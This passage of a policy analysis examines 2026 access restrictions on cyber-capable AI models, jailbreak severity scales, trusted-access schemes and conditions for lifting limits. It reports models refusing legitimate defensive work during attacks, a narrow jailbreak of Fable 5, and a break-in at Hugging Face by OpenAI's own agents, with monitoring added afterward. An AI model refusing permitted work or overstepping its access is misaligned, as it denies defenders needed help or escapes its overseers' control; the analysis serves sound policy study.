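|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model attacks about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
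| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two criteria measure how much harm a jailbreak could do, and the other two measure how likely people are to find and use it. Capability gain matters most. In Anthropic's version, a jailbreak that scores zero on it is at level 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

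Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it would have been serious then. Today the same jailbreak would be at level 0, because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

The Amazon finding would also be at level 0 by Anthropic's tests, since many other models could do the same. Yet it led the US government to restrict the model. A shared scale would have settled that dispute only if officials had accepted the company's tests of other models. CNAS therefore wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on models from across the industry. It also proposes somewhat different criteria, including depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long automated task. Depth seems worth adding because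 a complete cyberattack usually takes many steps.

Another weakness of Anthropic's capability criterion is that a jailbreak that lets thousands of beginners do what experts already can might get a low score, because the criterion measures whether a jailbreak helps experts and "not only novices". Commey's results suggest that misuse by such opportunistic attackers matters a great deal.

Anyone who wants near-zero misuse could aim for no jailbreaks at the scale's top two levels and accept some at the lower ones. But both scales cover only cybersecurity. Biology, where the case for a near-zero target is strongest, would need its own scale, probably with more weight on how much a jailbreak helps novices.

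In November, Kumari reported in *Explained* that the Forum was inviting comments on version 1.0 of its scale until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the scale in the meantime.

### OpenCode and Hugging Face

False refusals can do the most damage during an attack, when defenders have to show a model real malicious code. In October 2026 an intruder broke into an old system at OpenCode, which makes a popular AI programming tool, and gained access to keys belonging to 1.4% of the users of its paid service. These keys let a program use AI models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and charge the customer's account. One user reported losing $1,700, according to Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026).

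OpenCode's co-founder, Dax Raad, said the attackers kept trying to get into its systems for 48 hours, so his team ran defensive AI agents around the clock. The models helped at first, then refused to analyse the malicious code because it triggered their safety filters. The refusals ended when OpenCode gained access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's scheme for approved defenders. OpenCode had applied before the attack, and OpenAI happened to approve it while the attack was under way, according to Mint.

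In July, Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused to do much of Hugging Face's analysis of attack records, according to Fortune (2026). The records covered more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI cut the work from days to hours once staff switched to an open-weight model. Earlier that month, Anthropic had listed log analysis, incident response and malware analysis among the harmless uses that Fable 5's classifiers were not meant to block. The safeguards that customers encountered were evidently stricter than the company's written rules.

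Neither case shows how much extra harm the refusals did. OpenCode has not said how long its team went without help, and Hugging Face had the skill and hardware to run a substitute. A small company without either could have lost days. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet in advance a capable model they can run themselves during an attack, but it doesn't conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

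### Does trusted access solve the problem?

Trusted access should reduce false refusals without loosening limits for everyone. It worked for OpenCode, and approval can be quick. One security researcher wrote for AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked them in the morning and Anthropic approved them the same afternoon.

That speed may be unusual. Anthropic aims to give applicants a decision, or ask them for more information, within seven business days, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026. Customers who use Anthropic's models through another company's cloud service then wait about five more business days for Mythos. Even if Anthropic asks no further questions, the total can reach about 12 business days, or more than two weeks, compared with the two days that the attack on OpenCode lasted.

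Anthropic has three levels of approved access, and individuals can apply only for the lowest. At OpenAI, individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, but they can't apply for the more permissive Daybreak Red. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Defenders in the Blue tier therefore have to choose between the strongest model with its ordinary safeguards and an older model that refuses less.

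Some of Anthropic's access criteria can exclude honest applicants. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions against diversion are sensible, but they could shut out a hospital because of the country it is in. Anthropic also expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and warns that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

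Vetting applicants gives AI companies some power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depend on access to models. A firm that an AI company rejects could lose customers to an approved rival even if its staff are better.

The guidance for applicants gives no approval rates or typical waiting times, so it is hard to estimate how much approval reduces the total burden of false refusals on defenders. But the number of approved organisations puts a rough limit on the reduction. OpenAI's 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were about 1% of the defenders who might need advanced tools, by the earlier rough count. If each did ten times as much security work as an average defender outside the scheme, together they would do about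 9% of the work. Even if approval ended every false refusal for them, about 91% of the burden would remain.

Indirect access could reach many more people. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that security companies would build the model into their products. Customers would receive a patch or an alert but couldn't give the model instructions. This removes much of the need to vet each customer, because customers can't ask for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar scheme with partners such as CrowdStrike and Cisco, and acknowledges that too many defenders still lack access. These products are probably the cheapest way to help a hospital with routine repairs. They may be less useful in an unusual attack, when responders need to ask questions that the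 product's designers didn't expect.

Trusted access works best for large organisations that apply early and have staff to meet the security requirements. It therefore considerably reduces the burden of strict limits on the defenders who were already best protected, but has so far done much less for small organisations, independent researchers and anyone who first needs help during an attack.

### Emergency access

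Two Yale Law School students, writing in Mint, propose a "911 for AI cyberdefense". An American person or organisation under attack could ask the government for perhaps 72 hours of monitored access to leading models without the usual safeguards. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could help check who was asking, and lying to it would be a federal crime. Nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations already use CISA's free scanning service, and the agency has warned organisations of attacks more than 4,300 times since late 2022.

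The time limit would reduce the harm from mistaken approvals. Suppose the government approves 1,000 requests a month and 1% come from impostors. Those ten impostors would have a total of 30 days of access. With permanent access, they would have 300 days in the first month, and the total would keep growing every month after that.

Still, 72 hours is long enough to do serious damage. In Anthropic's tests, a small open-weight model took eight hours to combine two known flaws into a working exploit. The threat of prosecution won't deter many criminals abroad, and an attacker could break into a real company and apply in its name. CISA has also lost a third of its staff, so it might struggle to answer calls at night during a wave like the one in October.

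Removing all the safeguards seems unnecessary in most cases. OpenCode got the help it needed from Daybreak Blue, which keeps most of them. Emergency access at that level would let responders analyse malicious code but would still block most requests to write new attacks, so an impostor would gain much less.

Developers could also complete the slow identity checks before an attack. OpenAI already leaves Daybreak's looser safeguards off until an approved organisation turns them on. A developer could similarly vet the organisations on CISA's list in advance and activate their access only when they report an attack. The reviewer on duty would then only have to confirm that the call was genuine.

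## How the restrictions of 2026 began and ended

Most of the major restrictions of 2026 began because somebody doubted that a model's safeguards were good enough. They ended when the developer or the US government became satisfied with the safeguards.

| Model | Who decided | Limit began | Who had access at first | How it eased or ended | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | About 50 organisations | Fable 5, a version with safeguards, went public on 9 June | 63 days |
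| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | 12 June | No customers | Partly eased on 26 June, lifted on 30 June | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | 26 June | About 20 customers | Public release in the second week of July | Under two weeks |
| Astra | OpenAI | 7 August | OpenAI and selected testers | Public release by mid-October, with the strongest cyber tools still limited | Four to ten weeks |
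| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 30 September | Governments and trusted partners | Opened to paying users in mid-October | About two weeks |

Developers also limited some models built for security work. In April, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber alongside a larger trusted-access scheme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. In July, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to give defenders a head start (Quartz, 2026). Ordinary users lose little from such limits because they can still use the general models on which these security models are based.

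### Mythos Preview

Anthropic imposed the first limit itself. It had concluded that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

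Eleven outside companies and foundations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, got the model at launch. So did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic set no end date and no numerical target. It said that releasing models of this class widely depended on progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try those safeguards first on a less risky model. In August, Anthropic described the purpose of the restrictions differently, as giving defenders time to fix flaws before similar models reached the public or attackers.

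The purpose of the restrictions seems to resemble a capacity target, because it concerns how much repair defenders can do in time, while the condition for lifting them seems closer to a near-zero target for the most dangerous outputs. A developer can meet the condition long before achieving the purpose, and this seems to have happened. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

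The safeguards also seem to have become good enough very suddenly. On 2 June, when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, it still knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough for general release. It released Fable 5 a week later. Much of the work must have been done by 2 June, because Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Still, the two announcements are hard to reconcile unless AnthropicAI's final judgement that the safeguards were good enough came during that week.

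Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic took the view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Access to the model's full abilities remained limited after the release, since Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

### The June executive order

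On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary federal review of the most capable models. Its text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The review has three steps:

- Government agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
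- The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence for releasing AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part.

In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release, as AP (2026) did. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. If the government took 30 days and the partners then had 60, the public would wait 90 days.

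The length was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The difference matters because most defenders can't use the model during the government's review. Suppose a substitute will reach attackers four to seven months after a model is ready, whatever the developer does. A 14-day review would take up roughly 7% to 12% of the time available for repairs, a 30-day review 14% to 25%, and the draft's 90-day maximum 43% to 75%.

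The review set no target for how much misuse would be acceptable afterwards. The classified threshold might include numbers, but it only determines which models are capable enough to examine. The cap on review time suggests that officials gave some weight to the harms of delay, as a balancing approach would.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review, so the review was not in place during the June disputes. In early August, officials briefed some companies on a framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, companies still didn't know how long a review would take, who would carry it out or what the government hoped to learn.

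### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used its power over exports instead. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

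The suspension lasted only 18 days but was unusually broad. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If that means at least 200 million, the suspension withheld at least 3.6 billion user-days of access, at least 20 times as much as the hypothetical restriction A would withhold in 180 days. The real loss was much smaller, because people could still use Anthropic's other models and many would not have used Fable 5 every day.

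The directive didn't name Mythos Preview, an older model, and several vetted defenders in Glasswing could still use it, according to Techzine. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned after the directive that it could no longer have access.

#### The evidence

The trigger was the Amazon researchers' report that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. In its letter, the government didn't explain its security concern in detail. On the day of the suspension, Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

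Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent two weeks reviewing the report. Anthropic had an interest in finding that weaker models could do the same, but many outside security experts agreed. The government doesn't appear to have published its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had stronger evidence.

#### How it ended

On 26 June, the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The approval covered more than 100 US companies and institutions, but the government didn't reveal how it vetted them (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The approval also covered foreign staff at these organizations and at Anthropic,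 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*.

Officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Wingrove and Metz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that it was unclear which steps had satisfied the officials.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier to detect the reported technique. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for its tests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a letter from Lutnick reportedly recorded an agreement to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity.

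These promises may have mattered more than the classifier, because early access to future models gave the government something of lasting value.

#### What the government was aiming for

No official stated a target. A near-zero target would explain why a single narrow jailbreak was enough to suspend a model, and why officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. But the government allowed Fable 5 to return even though Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks. If officials did start with such a target, they gave it up within three weeks.

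The aim may instead have been to stop particular users from getting the models. Fatimah reports that the administration was worried about military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries. An export control suits that purpose better than a general limit on misuse would, though the ban on all foreign nationals also excluded people from allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

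Politics is another possible explanation. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit a model too, even though it had a better relationship with that company. It treated OpenAI more gently, so hostility to Anthropic may have affected how the government acted, even if that was not the main reason.

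### GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government eased the controls on Mythos 5. The administration asked for the limit and approved about 20 customers, whom OpenAI didn't name. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI considered the strongest version, Sol, better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks. OpenAI had also rated Sol below its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

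However, Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI had said Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit flaws in Chrome. That would explain the government's concern, and it also showed how quickly Anthropic's lead was shrinking. On 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and 24 days later one company had a model with similar results on this test.

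OpenAI said one reason for phasing the release was uncertainty, because other people might combine the model with tools in ways it had not foreseen. This reasoning appears closest to balancing with an option value, where a short delay is worthwhile if it reveals whether a release is safe. A preview with 20 approved customers can reveal faults and false refusals, but it reveals little about how criminals would use the model, so most of the useful information about misuse had to come from testers.

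The administration approved a wide launch after more testing and meetings with OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 in the second week of July. This was slightly later than June, the month a Lawfare summary gives for the end of both companies' restrictions. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published a test result the model had to achieve.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected less to the delay than to the government picking which customers were exempt from it. He said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea". A preview can give the chosen companies a commercial advantage as well as a defensive one. With no published criteria, a rejected company can't tell why it was left out.

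### Astra

OpenAI made the next major decision without a government request, though it told the White House. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. The company based this on several days of internal tests and on expert judgement.

A model can reach that level either by exploiting unknown flaws skillfully or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI didn't wait for proof that Astra could do either. Under this kind of rule, doubt leads to more restriction, which suits rare, very large harms better than ordinary misuse.

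The restriction also applied inside OpenAI. The company stopped internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

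Some of these measures were a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the system raised its most serious kind of alert, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

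In September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was indeed Critical. The model had found two previously unknown flaws during testing and combined them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. OpenAI still planned a general release because it had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and had added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. Only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber tools.

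More testing had made Astra look more dangerous, so OpenAI must have gone ahead because it was confident in the safeguards. It gave no figure for how much risk remained. It seems to have had something like a near-zero risk target for the most dangerous abilities and to have weighed risks against benefits for everything else.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including long automated ones unrelated to security. It also accepted that limiting the cyber tools would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses.

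The delay probably lasted between four and ten weeks. OpenAI had not given a release date in September, but by mid-October reviewers were comparing other models with the released version, GPT-6 Astra. The limit on the strongest tools lasted longer. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it again started with a small group of vetted customers.

OpenAI limited Sol, which it rated below Critical, to about 20 customers, but released Astra, a Critical model, to the public without its strongest tools. These decisions may be consistent, since Astra had stronger safeguards. But they show that a model's risk rating alone is a poor guide to how strictly its developer will restrict it.

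### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were a small group working mainly on cyber defence. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that Google would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough.

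Google could choose these users from an existing trusted-access scheme, the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* had introduced the program for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also lists healthcare providers and telecommunications services among the defenders that should get early access.

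About two weeks later, Google opened Argon to developers and businesses that pay for its API, and to subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans. Free users still had no access, according to Digital Trends. The Pro plan costs $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. That price would not stop many criminals, so the exclusion of free users was probably commercial.

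Google seems to have used the two-week delay mainly to finish testing, with early defensive use as an extra benefit. Its stated purpose for Fairwind was to give defenders a head start, which suggests a capacity target, but two weeks is too short for much repair. PHP's developers needed 71 days after the first report to fix the PHP2Shell flaws, about five times as long.

It is unclear what convinced Google that Argon was robust enough. Digital Trends' coverage of the wider release describes the model's prices, benchmark scores and usefulness to programmers, but doesn't mention any safety test it passed during those two weeks. Google may have had good results from such tests, but without seeing them, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction ended because the model met a standard or because the planned launch date arrived.

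### Access rules in December

By December, Anthropic was using the same two-part arrangement as in June for a newer pair of models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a public model that passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Security workers can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Cyber Verification Program. According to Anthropic, the programme has these levels:

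| Level | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | 25 | None |

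The two-day target for Defense Access is a clear improvement on October, when Anthropic aimed to answer all applications within seven business days. Applicants for a higher level also get any lower level they qualify for while they wait. This makes slow reviews less harmful, since a hospital's security team can get help with malware while it waits for permission to write exploits.

Higher levels of access have stricter requirements. For Red Team Access, an organisation must confirm that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation also needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and a recent report or client reference. New firms can't quickly meet the last two conditions, however skilled their staff are.

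Anthropic will tighten the security rules for Defense Access on 15 December. Users will need a phishing-resistant login, and their programs will no longer be able to use API keys, which work like passwords. Attackers can steal a key and use the model under a vetted customer's name, so this change reduces misuse without rejecting more applicants because of the work they do. It could still exclude small teams that can't change their systems in time.

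The Mythos restriction eased in stages, so it has no single end date. The public got a model of the same class, with safeguards, after 63 days. Anthropic announced the three levels on 6 October, 182 days after the original limit, and individual researchers could then apply for Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards. The restriction on the most dangerous abilities was still in force in early December, after about eight months.

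The government also still helps review every new application for Specialized Access, even though the June export controls have ended. According to Anthropic, former Glasswing members moved to this level without new approval for current models. If all 200 or so of them filled every place, only about 5,000 people would have this access. The June suspension may have given officials their role in these reviews, but Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview with them in April, and the executive order also proposed that the government help choose early users.

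### Targets and later evaluations

No decision-maker appears to have published a numerical target for misuse, responders' workload or net cost in any of these cases. The numbers they did publish measure other things. The executive order caps the government's review at 30 days, which limits delay but not harm. Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5 is the share of attempts blocked when they used one known technique. Anthropic also estimated that attacks on most of the new Glasswing partners could affect more than 100 million people. That estimate helped it choose whom to admit, but not when to admit everyone else.

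The later evaluations are also incomplete. In April, Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on the lessons of Project Glasswing, and it published results in May and a dashboard afterwards. These count the flaws that Mythos Preview found and that maintainers fixed, but they don't estimate how many attacks the restriction prevented or how many flaws the excluded defenders would have fixed with access.

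Anthropic's account of the June suspension explains the dispute and the new safeguards, but it came out on the day the controls ended, too early to measure the controls' effects. The government doesn't appear to have published an evaluation. For Astra, the nearest equivalent is OpenAI's test of its ordinary safeguards, which had been switched off for testing when the Hugging Face break-in happened. OpenAI believes they would have prevented the break-in. That is useful evidence about the safeguards, but it doesn't show what delaying Astra achieved.

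The five decisions were also made with little attention to responders' workload, and none made wider access depend on whether responders could handle more cases. Google opened Argon to paying users in October, when Sygnia was turning away victims of attacks. Argon may have had nothing to do with those attacks, and it may have helped some defenders.

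## How to write the conditions for tightening and lifting a limit

The condition for lifting a limit can be a date, a completed task or a measurement. For example, a developer might promise to release a model on 1 March, once maintainers have patched a list of flaws, or once fewer than 20 hospitals a month report a serious attack.

### Dates, tasks and indicators

A fixed date is the easiest condition to check, and it gives defenders a reason to hurry, but the limit ends on that date even if they aren't ready. In 2026, open-source maintainers patched about 23 of the flaws reported by Project Glasswing each week. At that rate, a 90-day limit would have ended after about 300 patches, with most of the reported flaws still open.

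Ending a limit when a named task is complete ties the ending to the limit's purpose, but the task may never be finished. A limit lasting until maintainers had patched every reported flaw would have continued indefinitely, because Anthropic was reporting about 149 flaws a week. Even if the list had been frozen on 22 May, maintainers would have needed 65 weeks at their existing pace to patch the roughly 1,500 flaws remaining. A usable task needs a short list that can't grow, such as the serious flaws in software that hospitals and water companies run. Commey suggests tying a defender-first window to milestones such as tested patches, protected assets, and support for organisations that could not otherwise ship a fix. Somebody other than the selected defenders should judge when they have finished, since a security company with early access may want to keep it.

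A limit tied to a measured indicator, such as the number of unpatched flaws, can change with events instead of following a plan, but people can manipulate the indicator. A team can shrink its backlog by closing reports unread, and a company can relabel a serious incident as a minor one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work to satisfy a condition regardless of its intent, and warns that someone who wants the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, add that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

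Indicators can also lag behind events. Suppose serious attacks double every month and victims take a month to discover and report them. When the reported count reaches 40, the true number is already 80. If the next monthly review is four weeks away, the true number will be almost 160 before anyone acts.

Finke notes that an absence of incidents is only weak evidence that relaxing a limit is safe, because the limit may be preventing them. Loosening the limit in small steps helps because reviewers can check how each step affects the number of incidents.

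### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, a task that had a timetable.

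| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' recommendations | 6 months | About 20 months |
| New policy | 3 months | About 18 months |
| Whole pause | Under 12 months | 38 months |

CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that the advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment of risks and benefits, which may explain some of the delay. But the timetable also wasn't binding, and when officials missed it, the pause continued.

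Few projects were at stake: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of US medical research, initially identified 18 that the pause might affect, according to the U.S. Government's (2014) answers to common questions. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said that the agency had continued to fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Exemptions make an overrun less harmful, but they probably also reduce the pressure to finish.

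The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the US health department issued a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Issuing the framework satisfied the condition whether or not the framework worked. Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University, told CIDRAP he would have liked to see it working first. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch doubted one of its eight criteria, which required that no safer method could answer the scientific question equally well. Researchers could always meet it by asking whether one particular strain can evolve to spread in ferrets, a question only a dangerous experiment can answer. Trying the framework on a few proposals before lifting the pause would have tested both concerns.

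The same problem came back in 2025. On 5 May, an executive order gave officials 120 days to replace the rules on such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also told the health department to suspend dangerous experiments until a new policy existed, Reason (2025) reports. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The deadline applied to the officials writing the policy, but missing it did not end the suspension. The new policy bars federal funding for research it classes as dangerous, so for some experiments the temporary suspension seems to have become a permanent ban.

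### The default when reviewers disagree

Both suspensions stayed in force if nobody made a decision, and this default matters most when the people in charge can't agree.

Suppose three reviewers meet every month and can override the default only by unanimous vote. Each independently reaches the right answer 70% of the time, so all three are right about 34% of the time. If the limit continues by default, a limit that should end will take about three reviews to lift, on average. If it lapses by default, a limit that should continue has a 66% chance of lapsing at the first review. A majority vote would get the right answer 78% of the time, so the choice of default would matter less.

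If reviewers make no decision, a limit should lapse or continue depending on which mistake would be easier to undo. A developer can tighten the limit on a hosted cyber model again, so that limit should lapse unless reviewers renew it. A limit on publishing weights, or on help with pandemic pathogens, should continue until reviewers agree to lift it.

Finke considers defaults for a different kind of limit, a hypothetical treaty between NATO members and China that caps the computing power used to train AI models. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed states criteria for ending the whole treaty because it has done its job. They mainly set out how a member can leave. Finke then grades possible conditions for relaxing an AI treaty, including these:

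| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | Medium |

Preparedness here includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects. Finke gives most weight to tracking the real risk but doesn't think anyone can yet specify how much preparedness is enough. Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members can't agree on the conditions, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. An extension needs agreement, so the limits would apparently lapse if the members agreed on nothing.

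A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outside country acquiring enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre.

A developer can work in the same order, imposing a limit before it knows how to end it, provided that it sets a date for publishing the conditions and says what happens if it misses that date. A notice period also suits release limits, since defenders can use a month's warning to prepare for wider access. But a company needs no treaty to lift its own limit, and five years is far too long, because a rival's model can make a release limit pointless within months.

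### A monthly review rule

A single rule can combine a date, an indicator and a test for substitutes. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer lets vetted security workers use a hosted cyber model up to a monthly cap. Reviewers meet every month to check the backlog of confirmed serious flaws in critical software that have no fix, and the number of serious incidents at hospitals and utilities.

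- They double the cap if the backlog is below 400 and incidents are below 20 at two reviews in a row.
- They halve the cap if the backlog is above 600 or incidents are above 40 at any one review.
- They end the limit if outside testers confirm that attackers can widely obtain, and afford to run, a model that does the same work.
- After 12 months the limit ends anyway, unless the reviewers publish reasons for renewing it for another three.

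| Review | Backlog | Incidents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 520 | 31 | No change |
| February | 390 | 18 | No change, but a first good review |
| March | 360 | 16 | Double the cap |
| April | 450 | 22 | No change |
| May | 390 | 19 | No change, but a first good review |
| June | 410 | 17 | No change, and the count of good reviews restarts |
| July | 630 | 28 | Halve the cap |
| August | 540 | 25 | End the limit, because a substitute is available |

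The levels should be based on what responders can handle. If maintainers can fix 100 flaws a week and receive 50 new ones, they can clear a backlog of 400 in eight weeks and one of 600 in twelve. Reviewers who think twelve weeks is too long should lower the upper level.

#### Why the two levels differ

If the reviewers used a backlog of 400 as the threshold for both loosening and tightening the cap, they could reverse themselves every few months. In March they doubled the cap, which raised the backlog from 360 to 450. With a single threshold, they would have had to halve the cap in April, and the backlog would then have fallen below 400 again. Companies can't plan their security work around a cap that keeps changing.

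Random variation causes the same trouble. Suppose the underlying backlog is steady at 500, but the monthly figure varies around it with a standard deviation of 50. With a single level of 500, about half the reviews would lead to tightening. If the limit is instead tightened above 600 and loosened only after two reviews in a row below 400, about 2% of reviews would wrongly lead to tightening, and the chance of any two consecutive reviews wrongly leading to loosening would be about 1 in 2,000. The gap between the two levels therefore has to be wider than the effect of one step plus the usual monthly variation.

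Alaga and Schuett make a similar suggestion for pauses in development. Before work resumes, a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed.

A wide gap also has a drawback. If the backlog settled at 500, the cap would stay the same, even if somewhat wider access would do more good than harm. The 12-month date prevents this from lasting forever.

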